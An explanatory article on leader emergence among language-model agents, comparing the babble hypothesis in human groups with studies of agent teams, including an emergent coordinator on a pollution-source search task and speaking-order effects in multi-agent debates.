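# Do leaders among language-model agents emerge through competence or through talking most?

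## What leadership means in a group with no appointed leader, and what human groups show

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to work through a task in many steps. Developers now often run agents in groups that exchange messages and divide the work. Some developers appoint a coordinator. In groups without one, an agent sometimes starts assigning jobs and settling disagreements, and the others go along with it.

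Human groups with no appointed leader can also come to follow one of their members. Psychologists call this leader emergence, and much of their debate has been about whether groups follow the member who is best at the task or the one who talks most. The second idea is called the babble hypothesis.

A group of agents that follows its most capable member loses little by having no appointed leader, but a group that follows its most talkative member can reach a worse answer than its best member would have given alone. Agents also tend to lose their record of earlier work, so it is unclear whether an agent that directs the others one day will still be doing so a few days later.

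### Agents, shared channels and memory

A language model takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. A developer can turn one into an agent by using software to run it in a loop. The software gives the model a text containing a goal, a list of possible actions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next action, such as a message to send or a command to run. The software carries out that action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A long task may take thousands of turns.

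Several agents can work together by posting to a shared space, usually a group chat or a forum. Each agent works from its own text. The software adds the other agents' posts to that text or lets the agent fetch them, and they affect what it writes next. Agents therefore know each other only by name and by what they post. Much of what marks out a leader in a meeting room, such as height, voice or a seat at the head of the table, is missing, but agents can still differ in how much they write, when they post and how they word it. Experimenters also often fix the order in which agents speak, whereas people in a meeting decide for themselves when to speak.

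A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's record of its own work grows with every turn, as do the messages from other agents, so a long-running agent eventually fills the window. The software then performs a context reset, in which it clears the text or replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues with only what it or the software saved. Many long-running agents therefore keep memory notes, which they write for themselves and reread after a reset.

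Suppose agent A has spent two days assigning work to B and C, and then all three are reset. A's position now depends on whether someone's notes mention it, or whether the old messages are still in the channel and the agents read them. But if A first took charge because its model tends to write long, assertive posts, it may do so again, since a reset doesn't remove that tendency.

### Three senses of leading

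Reports on groups use the word "leader" for three different things and often slide between them.

In one sense of leadership, an emergent leader is an agent that comes to direct the others without being appointed or elected. It gives instructions and the others carry them out. A researcher can check for this by counting how many of an agent's instructions in the message log the others acted on, since giving instructions that everyone ignores is not leading.

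Leadership can also mean influence, which is how far the group's final answer or action follows one agent's position. Measuring it requires recording each member's answer before the discussion and comparing it with the group's answer afterwards. An agent can have influence without giving instructions. For example, it can post a figure with a short argument, and the others can drop their own figures for it. This is a case of deference, which means adopting another agent's view or instruction in place of one's own.

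The last is recognition, where the other members name someone as leader on a questionnaire or in a vote. An elected leader may not go on to direct anyone.

Different members of the same group can lead in each of these ways. Three agents drawing up a budget might elect C, take their daily tasks from A and adopt B's total. A study that measured only one of these would be misleading about who led. Psychologists have mostly relied on recognition, or on ratings of influence that members fill in afterwards, because it is easy to ask people whom they saw as the leader. This makes their results, including those below, harder to apply to agents that hand out work.

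### Four rival predictors

Competence is how well a member does the task alone, measured separately from the group discussion. If researchers judged competence from the discussion, their measure would partly reflect how much each member talked, since someone who says nothing has little chance to show ability.

Talkativeness is how much a member says, counted in messages or words. The two counts can rank members differently, and whether language-model agents give extra weight to a long message is a separate question.

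Speaking first could matter independently of both competence and talking most. The first proposal gives the others something to agree with, and anyone who prefers a different answer has to object as well as propose. Sounding confident is distinct from speaking first or most, because a member can speak late and briefly without hedging.

Competence and talking tend to go together, since confident people often speak early and often, and people who know the answer have more to say. *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), a Louisiana State University article on recent research, gives the everyday version of the babble hypothesis, in which the people who take charge of meetings are not always the most experienced or knowledgeable. The strict form of the hypothesis is that only the quantity of speech matters. A weaker and more plausible form is that the amount a person speaks predicts who is seen as leader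 better than the quality of their speech does. Evidence that talk still matters after allowing for ability supports the weaker form, but establishing the strict one would also require showing that quality has no effect.

### Why a raw correlation settles little

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a researcher finds that talking and leadership correlate at 0.6. Members might become leaders because they talk more, or able members might both talk more and become leaders because of their ability. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

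The partial correlation is the standard way of pulling them apart. It gives the correlation between two quantities that is left once a third is held fixed. Write a for the correlation of leadership with talk, b for leadership with competence, and c for talk with competence. Then:

Leadership with talk, competence held fixed = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²) × (1 − c²))

Leadership with competence, talk held fixed = (b − a × c) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − c²))

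The product in the numerator is the part of the correlation that could arise because both quantities are correlated with the third. The denominator rescales the remainder so that it again runs from −1 to 1.

In an invented example, talk correlates with leadership at a = 0.6, competence with leadership at b = 0.4, and talk with competence at c = 0.5. Controlling for competence, the correlation between talk and leadership is (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5) / √(0.84 × 0.75), or about 0.50. Controlling for talk, the correlation between competence and leadership is (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.14. Leadership in this group is therefore related mainly to talk, and competence looked important largely because able members were talkative.

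Different invented figures give the opposite result. If leadership correlates with talk at 0.4 and with competence at 0.8, and talk still correlates with competence at 0.5, the numerator of the first formula is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the apparent effect of talk disappears.

This method can only hold fixed what somebody measured, so if the test of competence is crude, some of competence's effect is wrongly attributed to talk. It also cannot show whether talking leads to leadership or the other way round, since members may bring questions to a leader and so make the leader talk more. And if able members speak up and the group then follows them, holding talk fixed removes part of a real effect of competence. With the first set of invented figures, a standard regression splits competence's 0.4 into about 0.27 that runs through talk and 0.13 that does not. The 0.14 is therefore a fair measure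 of whether competence helps a member who talks no more than the others, but a poor measure of whether able members end up leading.

### Talk and timing in human groups

In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) tried to address this problem using 33 groups of students. They accepted that the raw correlation between speaking time and leader emergence is large and well established, but criticized earlier attempts to explain it. Some researchers had claimed a causal effect based on experiments that restricted what participants could say to one another or how much reliable information they had. Others had studied more natural discussions but had not always controlled for participants' traits or roles, which might influence both who talks and who leads.

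MacLaren and colleagues found that speaking time had a direct effect on leader emergence even after they controlled for intelligence, personality and gender. They also allowed for endogeneity, the possibility that whatever makes someone a leader also makes them talk more. This is the best evidence for the babble hypothesis among the human studies here, but it supports only the weaker form. An intelligent person can still be bad at the task, and controlling for intelligence does not control for the quality of what people say.

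*Signaling with babble?* (2025) is a newer test with a different group task and several types of conversation. Members who spoke more on average again came across more as leaders, but variability in speaking time did not have the same effect. The results also suggest that gender gaps in who emerges as leader come partly from listeners interpreting men's and women's speaking time differently, and not only from how much each speaks.

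Rennie, Prieur and Platt (2023) look more closely at the timing of talk in *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*. Sixteen undergraduates from one medical fraternity, a club with its own president and ranks, held four rounds of video calls in groups of four, with mostly new partners each time. The groups worked on a hidden profile task, in which everyone reads a short text about three options. The facts that all members share favour a wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are split up so that each person has some that nobody else has. After ten minutes of discussion, each member named a leader before learning whether the group had chosen correctly.

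Share of speaking time was the best predictor of who was named as leader, ahead of rank in the club. In the fitted model, an extra ten percentage points of speaking time roughly doubles the odds that another member names someone as leader, though the margin of error is wide, from about 1.4 times to about 3 times. The researchers also considered how many relevant facts each person contributed and how warm and competent the others rated that person, but the variable selection kept none of these.

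Emergent leaders spoke early and often but did not dominate the conversation throughout. The link between being named leader and share of speech was strongest in the first fifth of the meeting, where it accounted for about 19% of the variation, and fell to about 9% in the third and fourth fifths.

Rennie and colleagues view the groups' choices fairly favorably because emergent leaders also spent more time discussing the correct option, while people of high rank in the club did not. This is limited evidence, since their plots use each person's share of the group's talk about the correct option, which tends to rise with total talk. A hidden profile task also can't show who is competent alone, because it deliberately splits the decisive facts among members. The study measured recognition as a leader and amount of talk, but competence only as it appeared in the discussion. It was also small,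 with 16 people from one club.

*Social bonding in groups of humans selectively increases inter-status information exchange* (Ni, Yang and Ma, 2024) describes the human setting closest to a chat between agents. Its 528 participants, in 176 groups of three strangers, had four minutes to elect a leader and discuss strategy for possible contests with other groups, typing to each other under anonymous labels. The leader's role was symbolic and carried no power. In 85% of groups there was only one candidate, and 37.5% of the leaders had nominated themselves.

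Leaders sent about two more messages than followers and wrote more text in total. They spoke first in 40.3% of groups, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance, so speaking first helped only a little.

Ni and colleagues counted messages over the same four minutes that included the vote, so some of the leaders' extra messages may have come after they had won and begun acting as leaders. Leaders also reported wanting the role more than followers did, which could explain both why they talked more and why they won. Other experimenters have held elections around Lost at Sea, a survival exercise with a scored answer, but this study did not test anyone's ability at the task, so there was no score to show whether a group had picked its most able member.

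In one part of the experiment, Ni and colleagues randomly gave about half the groups a bonding exercise, in which members wore matching vests and chatted about what they had in common. Followers in those groups rated their leader's influence at 6.97 on average, compared with 6.27 in the others. Some of a leader's standing evidently came from how members felt about their group rather than from the leader's skill at strategy.

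### Confidence taken for competence

Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, argue that assertive, forceful people gain influence by behaving in ways that make them look competent, whether or not they are. This would explain why they gain influence even though most theories of groups hold that assertiveness alone should not be enough.

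*Survival of the loudest* (Paton, 2009), an article on a management news site, described the two experiments. In the first, 68 undergraduates in groups of four planned an imaginary non-profit organisation on camera. The members then watched the tapes and rated one another's influence and competence, and independent judges rated them too. In the second, another 100 undergraduates in groups of four competed for a $400 prize by solving maths problems from the entrance test for business schools. Beforehand they told the researchers, but not each other, their scores on the maths part of the SAT, the American college admission test.

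The second experiment is especially useful because it comes close to having all three measurements: ratings of leadership, a count of how often people offered answers, and a test of ability outside the group. The quarter of participants with the highest dominance scores gave answers 63% of the time and the lowest quarter 36%, although the two were equally able. Those who spoke up most were rated the best leaders and the best at maths. Across the two experiments, fellow members, outside observers and research staff all rated dominant people as more competent, even after Anderson and Kilduff controlled for actual ability.

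Anderson's explanation is that dominant people took charge by speaking first and sounding confident. "They jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said", he told Scientific American, in *Confidence Wins over Smarts*. The magazine added that the talkative students gave more wrong answers than quieter ones, but this mostly follows from their answering more often. Of two equally able people, the one who answers more often will give more wrong answers and more right ones.

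The result may understate how much ability matters in general. College students' test scores usually vary less than those of the general population, and ability cannot do much to separate leaders from followers when everyone is about equally good. The design also does not separate the effect of speaking first from that of sounding sure, because the dominant students did both.

### Evidence that ability counts

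Across a much larger body of research, more intelligent people do lead more often or better, though the effect is modest. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 independent samples from 96 sources and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.21. Correcting for range restriction, which occurs when the people in a sample are similar in ability, raised the estimate to 0.27. Squaring 0.27 gives about 0.07, so intelligence is associated with roughly 7% of the variation in leadership between people.

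Judge and colleagues found that intelligence was linked to leadership just as strongly when leadership was measured objectively as when it was measured by people's perceptions. This counts against the idea that intelligence merely improves a leader's image. But perceived intelligence correlated with leadership more strongly than written test scores did, as Anderson and Kilduff's account would predict. The link also varied with how much stress the leader was under and how directive the leader was. That fits cognitive resource theory, according to which a leader's intelligence helps a group only if the leader can think clearly and tells the others what to do. These figures cover leadership in general, including settings very different from a leaderless discussion. They are also raw correlations that do not hold talk fixed, so part of the link may arise because more intelligent people talk more.

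What people say may also matter more in some groups than in others. Communication researchers have consistently found that people who talk more tend to emerge as leaders, but have disagreed about whether the content of the talk adds anything. Some evidence suggests that content matters in standing groups whose task has real consequences for the members, but not among strangers doing a one-off exercise. This is probably because members of a standing group find out over time whose suggestions worked. Most of the experiments above used strangers or one-off tasks, the conditions that most favour leadership based on the amount of talk rather than its content. Agents that work together for weeks are more like a standing group, but only if their notes record who turned out to be right.

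## A leader that emerged among identical agents searching for a pollution source

People differ in ability, so researchers who study human groups have to test it. A developer can remove that difference among agents by running several copies of one model. If one copy ends up directing the rest, the reason must be what it happened to find, when it posted or what it wrote, rather than a better model.

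Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran hundreds of groups of this kind, mainly to learn how to spend a fixed computing budget. On most tasks, ten separate teams of ten agents reached a better top score than a hundred agents working alone. The ten teams also beat a single team of a hundred on every task where the researchers tried one. The researchers then analysed the agents' messages and found that one agent in a five-agent run had directed its teammates for about five hours.

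### Copies of one model and a shared forum

The agents were copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that Wang and colleagues ran on their own hardware. Each agent had 12 hours, its own context window and its own sandbox, an isolated environment for writing and running code. Teammates shared only a forum, where they could post titled notes, list the titles or open a note in full. The forum software attached the poster's best score so far to every post, so the others could see who was ahead.

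No agent had a role, and the instructions did not mention a leader or a division of work. Agents were asked to post clear successes and failures with the measured score, and to scan the titles before starting a new experiment, but posting and reading were otherwise optional. The instructions also described the agents as working independently, which if anything discouraged leadership.

The leader emerged on Borden Source Inversion, one of 134 day-long tasks in *EdgeBench* (2026), which was built by the research group ByteDance Seed. An agent gets noisy readings from monitoring wells and has to work out where groundwater pollution came from. Its answer is nine numbers giving the source's position, size, concentration, start time and duration. A separate program, the judge, scores the answer mostly by how well it predicts readings from other wells and later dates. Agents see their scores but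 not those readings. Very strong answers score above 100.

An agent could submit only once every two minutes, which allows at most 360 answers in 12 hours. Two agents that try the same nine numbers waste a turn, so a team benefits if someone keeps track of who is trying what. Most teams did this without a leader. In 86% of the teams on this task, agents began announcing the numbers they were about to try, and once one agent started, 88% of its teammates followed. But in the two runs where Wang and colleagues could match announcements to submissions, a third of the announcements named a combination that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

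About a hundred copies also did the task alone, averaging 49.1 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 18.9. Because the copies are identical, this average measures the competence of every team member, and even large differences between their runs don't reflect differences in ability.

### How rarely a leader emerged

Wang and colleagues searched the posts of 707 runs, covering 11 tasks and teams of 2 to 32 agents, for instructions that one agent addressed to a teammate by name. Only 149 runs contained eight or more such instructions. In just five of these, or 0.7% of all runs, one agent gave most of the instructions throughout, and all five were small teams on the pollution task. Elsewhere the most directive agent typically wrote about a third of the instructions. That is more than an equal share in a team of five or ten, but most of the instructions still came from their teammates.

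These counts are approximate because the researchers found instructions by searching for particular words and then reading samples of the matches. This method misses an agent that leads only through general rules, such as telling the whole team to stop testing something. The counts also don't measure whether agents obeyed the instructions, which the researchers checked only in the run they read in full.

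Looser definitions produce many more leaders. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests up to 100 copies of a model, each holding part of the data needed for an answer. It defined an emergent leader as an agent that received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages, and found leaders in 22% to 28% of runs, depending on difficulty. But an agent can receive many messages because it is collecting everyone's figures, without directing anybody. Some of the prompts also suggested using a coordinator.

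Runs with such a leader succeeded less often than runs without one. The rates were 57% against 62% on the easiest tasks, 24% against 59% on the middle level, and 0% against 33% on the hardest. *Silo-Bench* suggests that the central agent gets more data than it can handle. Team size might also explain some of the gap. The strongest model's success rate fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100, so if leaders emerge more often in large teams, those teams would lower the average for runs with leaders.

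Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, found almost no sign of leaders in the message traffic of programming teams made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for channels between two agents that carried far more than an even share of the traffic. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on one task and two among 1,077 on the other. They recorded who messaged whom but not what the messages contained, so they would have missed an agent that gave orders in an ordinary number of messages. Some teams could still have had a leader like the one described below.

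The same two researchers found that the task largely determines who talks to whom. This may be why all five teams with a leader worked on the pollution task. In that task, submission turns are scarce and the search splits easily into pieces, so a coordinator has something to assign.

### The run hour by hour

The five agents, labelled agent_0 to agent_4, wrote 494 posts. These contained 56 instructions to named teammates, and agent_2 wrote 31 of them, compared with an equal share of about 11.

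| Hours into the run | What happened | Team's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | agent_4 reports a good region of the search | 56.7 |
| 1.6 | agent_2 starts coordinating | 60.3 |
| 3.1 | the relay reaches its third step | 66.6 |
| 6.7 | agent_2 stops coordinating | 67.9 |
| 12 | the run ends | 73.05 |

Eight minutes after agent_4 reported its find, agent_2 posted a plan for the whole team. It thanked agent_4, listed the settings everyone should hold fixed and took some of the remaining directions for itself. It left agent_1 the experiments agent_1 had already announced, but corrected one of the numbers.

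Next agent_2 began ruling out parts of the search. It warned that increasing the source's z coordinate had given a score of only 5.7 and told the others not to try it. agent_1 still expected that direction to help, while agent_0 expected a very low score. agent_2 said it would settle the question with one test, and wrote down beforehand which result would prove agent_0 right and require agent_1 to drop the idea. The test scored 10.4, and agent_2 declared the direction closed for everyone. agent_2 was not neutral, since it had already warned against the direction, but it had decided in advance how to interpret the result, and the score came from the judge.

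By the third hour the team was following a ridge, a line of answers along which the score rises slowly. agent_2 queued the next steps, assigned each one to a named teammate, and revised the queue when a new score gave it reason to. The others did as it asked. Wang and colleagues checked this against the judge's log and the forum's record of who had opened which post. In one case agent_2 assigned a step to agent_3, which opened the post within about two minutes and announced the attempt less than a minute later. The judge logged agent_3's submission about two and a half minutes after that.

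At 4.8 hours agent_4 wasted a turn by submitting the same numbers as agent_2. agent_2 then kept the main line of search for itself and told agent_4 to wait. agent_4 agreed, and its submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 every 20 minutes, against a limit of ten. About fifty minutes later agent_2 also took the step that agent_4 had been waiting to try, and agent_4 again agreed to wait. The team lost roughly a dozen attempts because of the wait.

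This is the clearest example of deference in the run. The task instructions in these experiments stated that each agent's own best score would be its final score, but agent_4 stopped searching anyway. It gave up little, however, because it kept resubmitting the team's newest best answer and so got the same score as the others.

### Why agent_2 and not another copy

agent_4 made the discovery and agent_2 became the leader, so finding the best answer was not enough to lead. agent_2 did not post first either. The forum appears to have numbered posts in order, and agent_2's plan is number 22. What set that post apart was that it covered everyone's work, whereas agent_1, for example, had announced only its own experiments. It also came straight after a breakthrough, when the whole team had a reason to change course.

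Being right probably helped agent_2 keep its position. At 2.9 hours agent_1 withdrew its theory after the judge's score contradicted it, and posted that agent_2's plan had been correct. The students in Anderson and Kilduff's maths groups had no such check on the people who spoke up first. Destefanis and Aste describe what can happen when nobody settles a dispute. In their programming task, teams of eight discussed the same question about rounding in all ten runs, never agreed on an answer and failed every time. No judge scored their attempts along the way, and the question fell between two agents' jobs, so neither was responsible for it.

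It's harder to say whether agent_2 led because it talked most. Wang and colleagues report the total number of posts in the run but not how many each agent wrote, and they give no word counts. Teammates named agent_2 in 302 posts, so agent_2 can have written at most the other 192, or 39% of the total. An equal share is about 99, so agent_2 could still have posted the most. It wrote at least four of the ten posts numbered 22 to 31, the period in which it took over, when an equal share would have been two.

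Agent_2 coordinated the team through those four posts, so they can't show whether it led because it posted more or posted more because it was leading. Posts from before the takeover would be better evidence, but the whole team had written only 21 by then, so no agent could have gained much of an advantage through volume alone.

A high message count can also mean that an agent knows little. In some of Destefanis and Aste's runs, teams of eight worked from a specification split into four parts, so four agents held none of it. Those four sent 62% of all messages because they had to ask the others for everything, but they did not become hubs. Under the babble hypothesis, they would have been the most likely leaders.

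agent_2 certainly sounded sure of itself, with words such as "CLOSED" and "SETTLED" in capitals. But in 99% of this model's runs most agents used capitalised tags, so that alone would not have made agent_2 stand out. Nobody measured how much each agent hedged.

### Whether the leadership paid off

The team gained about six points in the first hour and a half of agent_2's coordination, then little more than one point in the next three and a half hours. Agent_2 stopped coordinating before the 12-hour run ended, and the score then rose by another five points. Wang and colleagues do not explain why agent_2 stopped. Work it had organised may have contributed to the later gain, but it's also possible that the relay had kept all five agents on one ridge for too long.

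The run finished fourth of ten five-agent runs on the task. A rough estimate of what five copies would have achieved without communicating is also possible. Solo scores on this task are close to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected best of five draws from such a distribution lies about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

49.1 + 1.16 × 18.9 ≈ 71

The same method gives 78 for the best of ten solo agents, close to the 79.9 that Wang and colleagues measured. So the led team's 73.05 is only slightly better than the score expected from five independent copies, and the difference is well within the ordinary variation between runs.

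The researchers call the run an observation and make no causal claim from it. Their caution is justified, because when Destefanis and Aste ran one set of teams twice with the same model and identical prompts, messaging grew with team size at clearly different rates in the two runs on one of their two tasks. If five identical agents repeated the pollution task, a different one might take charge, or none might.

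### Whether agents defer to whoever is ahead

Agents do not seem to have deferred to the teammate with the highest score, even though the forum showed everyone's score. Wang and colleagues counted how often a post agreed with a particular teammate or rejected what it had posted in 203 runs of the pollution task and a machine-learning task. The agent that was ahead at the time received 17.5% of the agreements and 17.5% of the rejections. If the others had deferred to it, its share of the agreements should have been larger.

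Agents agreed with one another more than three times as often as they disagreed. If a team's posts contained 300 agreements and 100 rejections, the leading agent would receive 17.5% of each, or about 53 agreements and 18 rejections, the same three-to-one ratio as everyone else. That 17.5% is hard to interpret without the team's size, since an equal share is 50% in a team of two and about 3% in a team of 32.

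Agents that scored well got a little more attention. The best-scoring agent's posts received 1.26 times an equal share of reads, and the worst-scoring agents' posts received 0.85 times. In a team of ten, where an equal share is 10%, that would be about 12.6% and 8.5% of reads.

The agents did follow scores. In one nine-agent run on the pollution task, after one agent posted a new best answer, six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine agents finished with the same score. This is influence without leadership, and it comes mostly from the result, because an agent that copies an answer the judge has just scored is relying more on the judge than on the teammate who found it.

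Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a similar rule in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. Their agents were also identical and had no assigned roles, and they were told to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. Software did part of the job that agent_2 did itself. The file system let only one agent claim each numbered slot, and each agent then had to declare an approach different from those already claimed.

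Teams of five working this way completed 8.0% of attempts at a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. On a set of computer tasks where feedback could not reliably rank partial solutions, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that missing scores are also why some other teams lose their best member's expertise by averaging everyone's views.

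### Teams with an assigned manager

Wang and colleagues also tried appointing a leader. In teams of ten, they instructed agent_0 to act as orchestrator, planning the work and giving each of the other nine agents a part of it. These managed teams did worse than both teams with a forum and agents working alone, at every budget, on the pollution task, the machine-learning task and a task of writing fast code for graphics chips. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while forum teams of ten averaged 76.5 and agent_2's team, which had only five agents, scored 73.05.

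The researchers blame a bottleneck, because workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share findings only through it. But the experiment both put one agent in charge and removed the forum, so the workers could no longer see one another's results. Their instructions also told them not to start their own work while idle. In the team with agent_2, the other agents could read every post, check agent_2's claims against the judge's scores, and keep working if no order came.

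Destefanis and Aste tested a milder version, in which one agent's prompt named it coordinator but all the agents could still message each other. This did not reliably raise or lower success rates. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that cutting the workers off from each other did more damage than putting one agent in charge.

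## When the weaker agents speak before the stronger one

The agents on the pollution task were all copies of the same model, so that task can't show whether a group listens to a more capable member. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one stronger agent in a group with two weaker ones and changed only when it spoke. If groups follow ability, the stronger agent should win its disagreements whenever it speaks, but if they follow whoever speaks first, it should win far fewer when the others speak before it.

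### Three agents, four rounds

Xu and colleagues had groups of three agents answer multiple-choice questions. In each group, two agents were copies of a weaker model and the third ran on a stronger one. The researchers paired each of five weaker models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, with each of two stronger ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, for ten pairings in all. None of the seven was among the most capable models available when the study appeared in September 2026.

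The 798 questions came from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (a range of academic subjects), and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). Each model also answered every question alone, a direct test of competence that most of the human studies lacked. The weaker models averaged 41.29% and the stronger ones 62.32%.

Three agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, so each debate had twelve messages. In the first round, the first speaker saw only the question, the second also saw the first one's answer, and the third saw both earlier answers. From the second round on, every agent read the whole discussion before each turn. Each message contained an answer and a very brief justification. The majority answer in the fourth round became the group's answer. Every group debated each question twice, once with the strong agent speaking first and once with it speaking last.

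### Whose answer the group adopted

Someone reading the transcripts could easily misjudge who influenced whom. An agent that speaks last has read two answers before it writes anything, and it may drop its own answer without ever mentioning it. Xu and colleagues therefore took the answers that the models gave alone as each side's starting position. They kept only the questions on which the two sides' solo answers differed and the group ended on one of those two answers. That left about 45% of the questions, and on these:

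Strong agent's influence = questions on which the group ended with the strong agent's solo answer / all questions kept

The weaker side's influence is the remainder, so the two always add up to 100%.

On questions of this kind, the group ends on the strong agent's answer about 80% of the time when that agent speaks first and about 59% when it speaks last. The weaker agents therefore double their share, from about 20% to 41%, by going first. On average, the strong agent still wins most disagreements in either order, even though it has one vote against two.

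Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but a strong agent that speaks last also faces two agents that have probably already agreed with each other. Those two run on the same model, and one has just read the other's answer. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from this majority rather than from speaking order. Putting the strong agent in the middle would have helped to separate these effects, but the researchers tested it only in first and last place.

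Accuracy changed much less than influence. Groups got 68.78% of questions right with the strong agent first and 66.43% with it last. The 21-point change in influence covers only the 45% of questions on which influence is defined, so order changed the winning side on roughly 9 or 10 of every 100 questions. Accuracy differed by only 2.3 points because both sides were wrong on many of those questions, and the weaker side was right on some.

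Both figures are above the 62.32% that the strong models scored alone, so on average the groups beat their best member. Splitting the results by strong model gives a less cheerful picture for one of the two:

| Strong model | Accuracy alone | Influence when first | Influence when last | Group accuracy, strong agent first | Group accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 73% | 48% | 63.5% | 61.6% |
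| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 87% | 69% | 74.1% | 71.2% |

When Gemini 3 Flash spoke last, the groups did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash, their best member, did alone.

The groups with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least nine points higher than their best member did alone, whatever the speaking order. Xu and colleagues take the average gain as a sign that weaker agents contribute useful information. That may be right, but an agent working alone answered once, with a very brief explanation, while an agent in a debate had four turns to reconsider. A fairer comparison would give the strong agent four turns alone.

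### A larger lead in ability helps

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order effect depends on how much better the strong agent is, measured by the difference between the two models' solo scores. At the average gap of about 21 percentage points, speaking first raised the strong agent's influence by 21 points. Each additional point of gap reduced this advantage by about 0.39 points. A strong agent with a 31-point lead would therefore gain about 17 points from speaking first, and one with an 11-point lead about 25.

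A larger ability gap between the agents did not cancel the order effect within the range tested. The accuracy lost by putting the stronger agent last did not shrink significantly as the gap grew. At the estimated rate, the loss would reach zero only at a gap of about 76 points, more than twice the average gap in the most unequal pairing.

Speaking order can matter a lot when two agents are nearly equal. In the closest pairing, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only about eight points higher than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when each worked alone. On SuperGPQA, the stronger model won 80% of disagreements when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. Across all 40 combinations of pairing and question set, the stronger agent won less than half of its disagreements in 12 combinations when it spoke last and in one when it spoke first.

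### Telling the strong agent to hold its ground

In one debate, the agents were asked what determines the dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel onto a shaft. When it answered alone, the strong agent correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two weaker agents spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. The strong agent deferred to them in its first message without giving its own answer, and all three kept the wrong answer to the end, with no disagreement in the transcript.

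Xu and colleagues then tried to counteract it with personality prompts, which tell an agent to behave like a person with a certain trait. They kept the strong agent speaking last and varied agreeableness and extraversion, two of the five traits in a standard model of personality. The low-agreeableness prompt told an agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence.

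When prompted for low agreeableness, the strong agent kept the shaft diameter as its answer and argued that the thickness of the key follows from it. Both weaker agents switched in the second round. Across all the debates, this prompt raised the strong agent's influence by 9.55 points, from 58.83% to 68.38%, a little under half of what it had lost by speaking last. Accuracy rose by 1.64 points. A prompt for high agreeableness lowered the strong agent's influence by 11.07 points and the group's accuracy by 5.13 points.

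An agent told to keep its answer will change it less often. But the strong agent has only one of three votes, so the group can't end on its answer unless at least one weaker agent also gives it. Stubbornness alone therefore can't explain the extra influence.

The gain in accuracy is less certain. As a check, the researchers tried shorter prompts that named the trait without explaining how to behave, with only GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Low agreeableness in the strong agent again gave the best accuracy of the eight prompts, at 74.17%, but the same pair of models had scored about 74.4% with no personality prompt.

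Extraversion is more relevant to the babble hypothesis, because the prompt for high extraversion told an agent to present its reasoning confidently and assertively, and it generally made justifications longer. But whichever side received an extraversion prompt lost three to four points of influence, with little difference between high and low extraversion. Low agreeableness had no consistent effect on length, so longer messages don't explain how the strong agent regained influence. All these messages were short, though, and much longer ones might have had an effect.

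### Why more influence did not always mean better answers

Giving the strong agent more influence did not improve accuracy in two of Xu and colleagues' tests, although it should usually help because that agent was right more often than the weaker ones. When they made the strong agent less agreeable and the weaker agents more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose further, to 71.43%, but accuracy fell from 68.08% to 67.23%. Making only the weaker agents more agreeable raised the strong agent's influence by 3.76 points and left accuracy unchanged.

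Suppose, as an invented example, that the two sides disagree on 100 questions, and the strong agent is right on 55, the weaker side on 10 and neither on 35. A group that always follows the strong agent gets 55 right. A group that follows the strong agent except when the weaker side has the better argument could get up to 65, although the strong agent's influence would be lower there than the 100% it has in the first group. Agreeable weaker agents probably give up some of those 10 correct answers along with their wrong ones.

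A group can follow its most capable member too closely. The best arrangement in these experiments had a strong agent that defended its answer and weaker agents that were not told to defer.

### First speakers in other tasks

No agent in these debates gave instructions or divided up work, so Xu and colleagues measured influence and competence but not leadership. They did not measure talkativeness in the usual sense either, since every agent had four turns and instructions to be brief. They also set the speaking order. In an open chat, agents post when they are ready, so a more capable agent might post first more often, or might work longer before posting. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of speaking first, but not which agents would speak first if they could choose. Early proposals can win in open chats too. In the AI Village, a public project in which agents work together over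 months, an early proposal beat a better one.

Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the effect, because an agent can adopt someone else's answer by repeating a letter. Results from other kinds of tasks are mixed.

*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) reports thousands of debates between two agents on contested topics, such as whether schools should ban junk food. Both agents in a debate used the same model, and each had instructions to persuade the other. The researchers were mainly studying how abusive language affects a debate, but they also recorded which agent spoke first. The first speaker won 68% to 69% of debates with Llama 3.1, 66% with GPT-OSS and 58% to 62% with Mistral, compared with 50% by chance.

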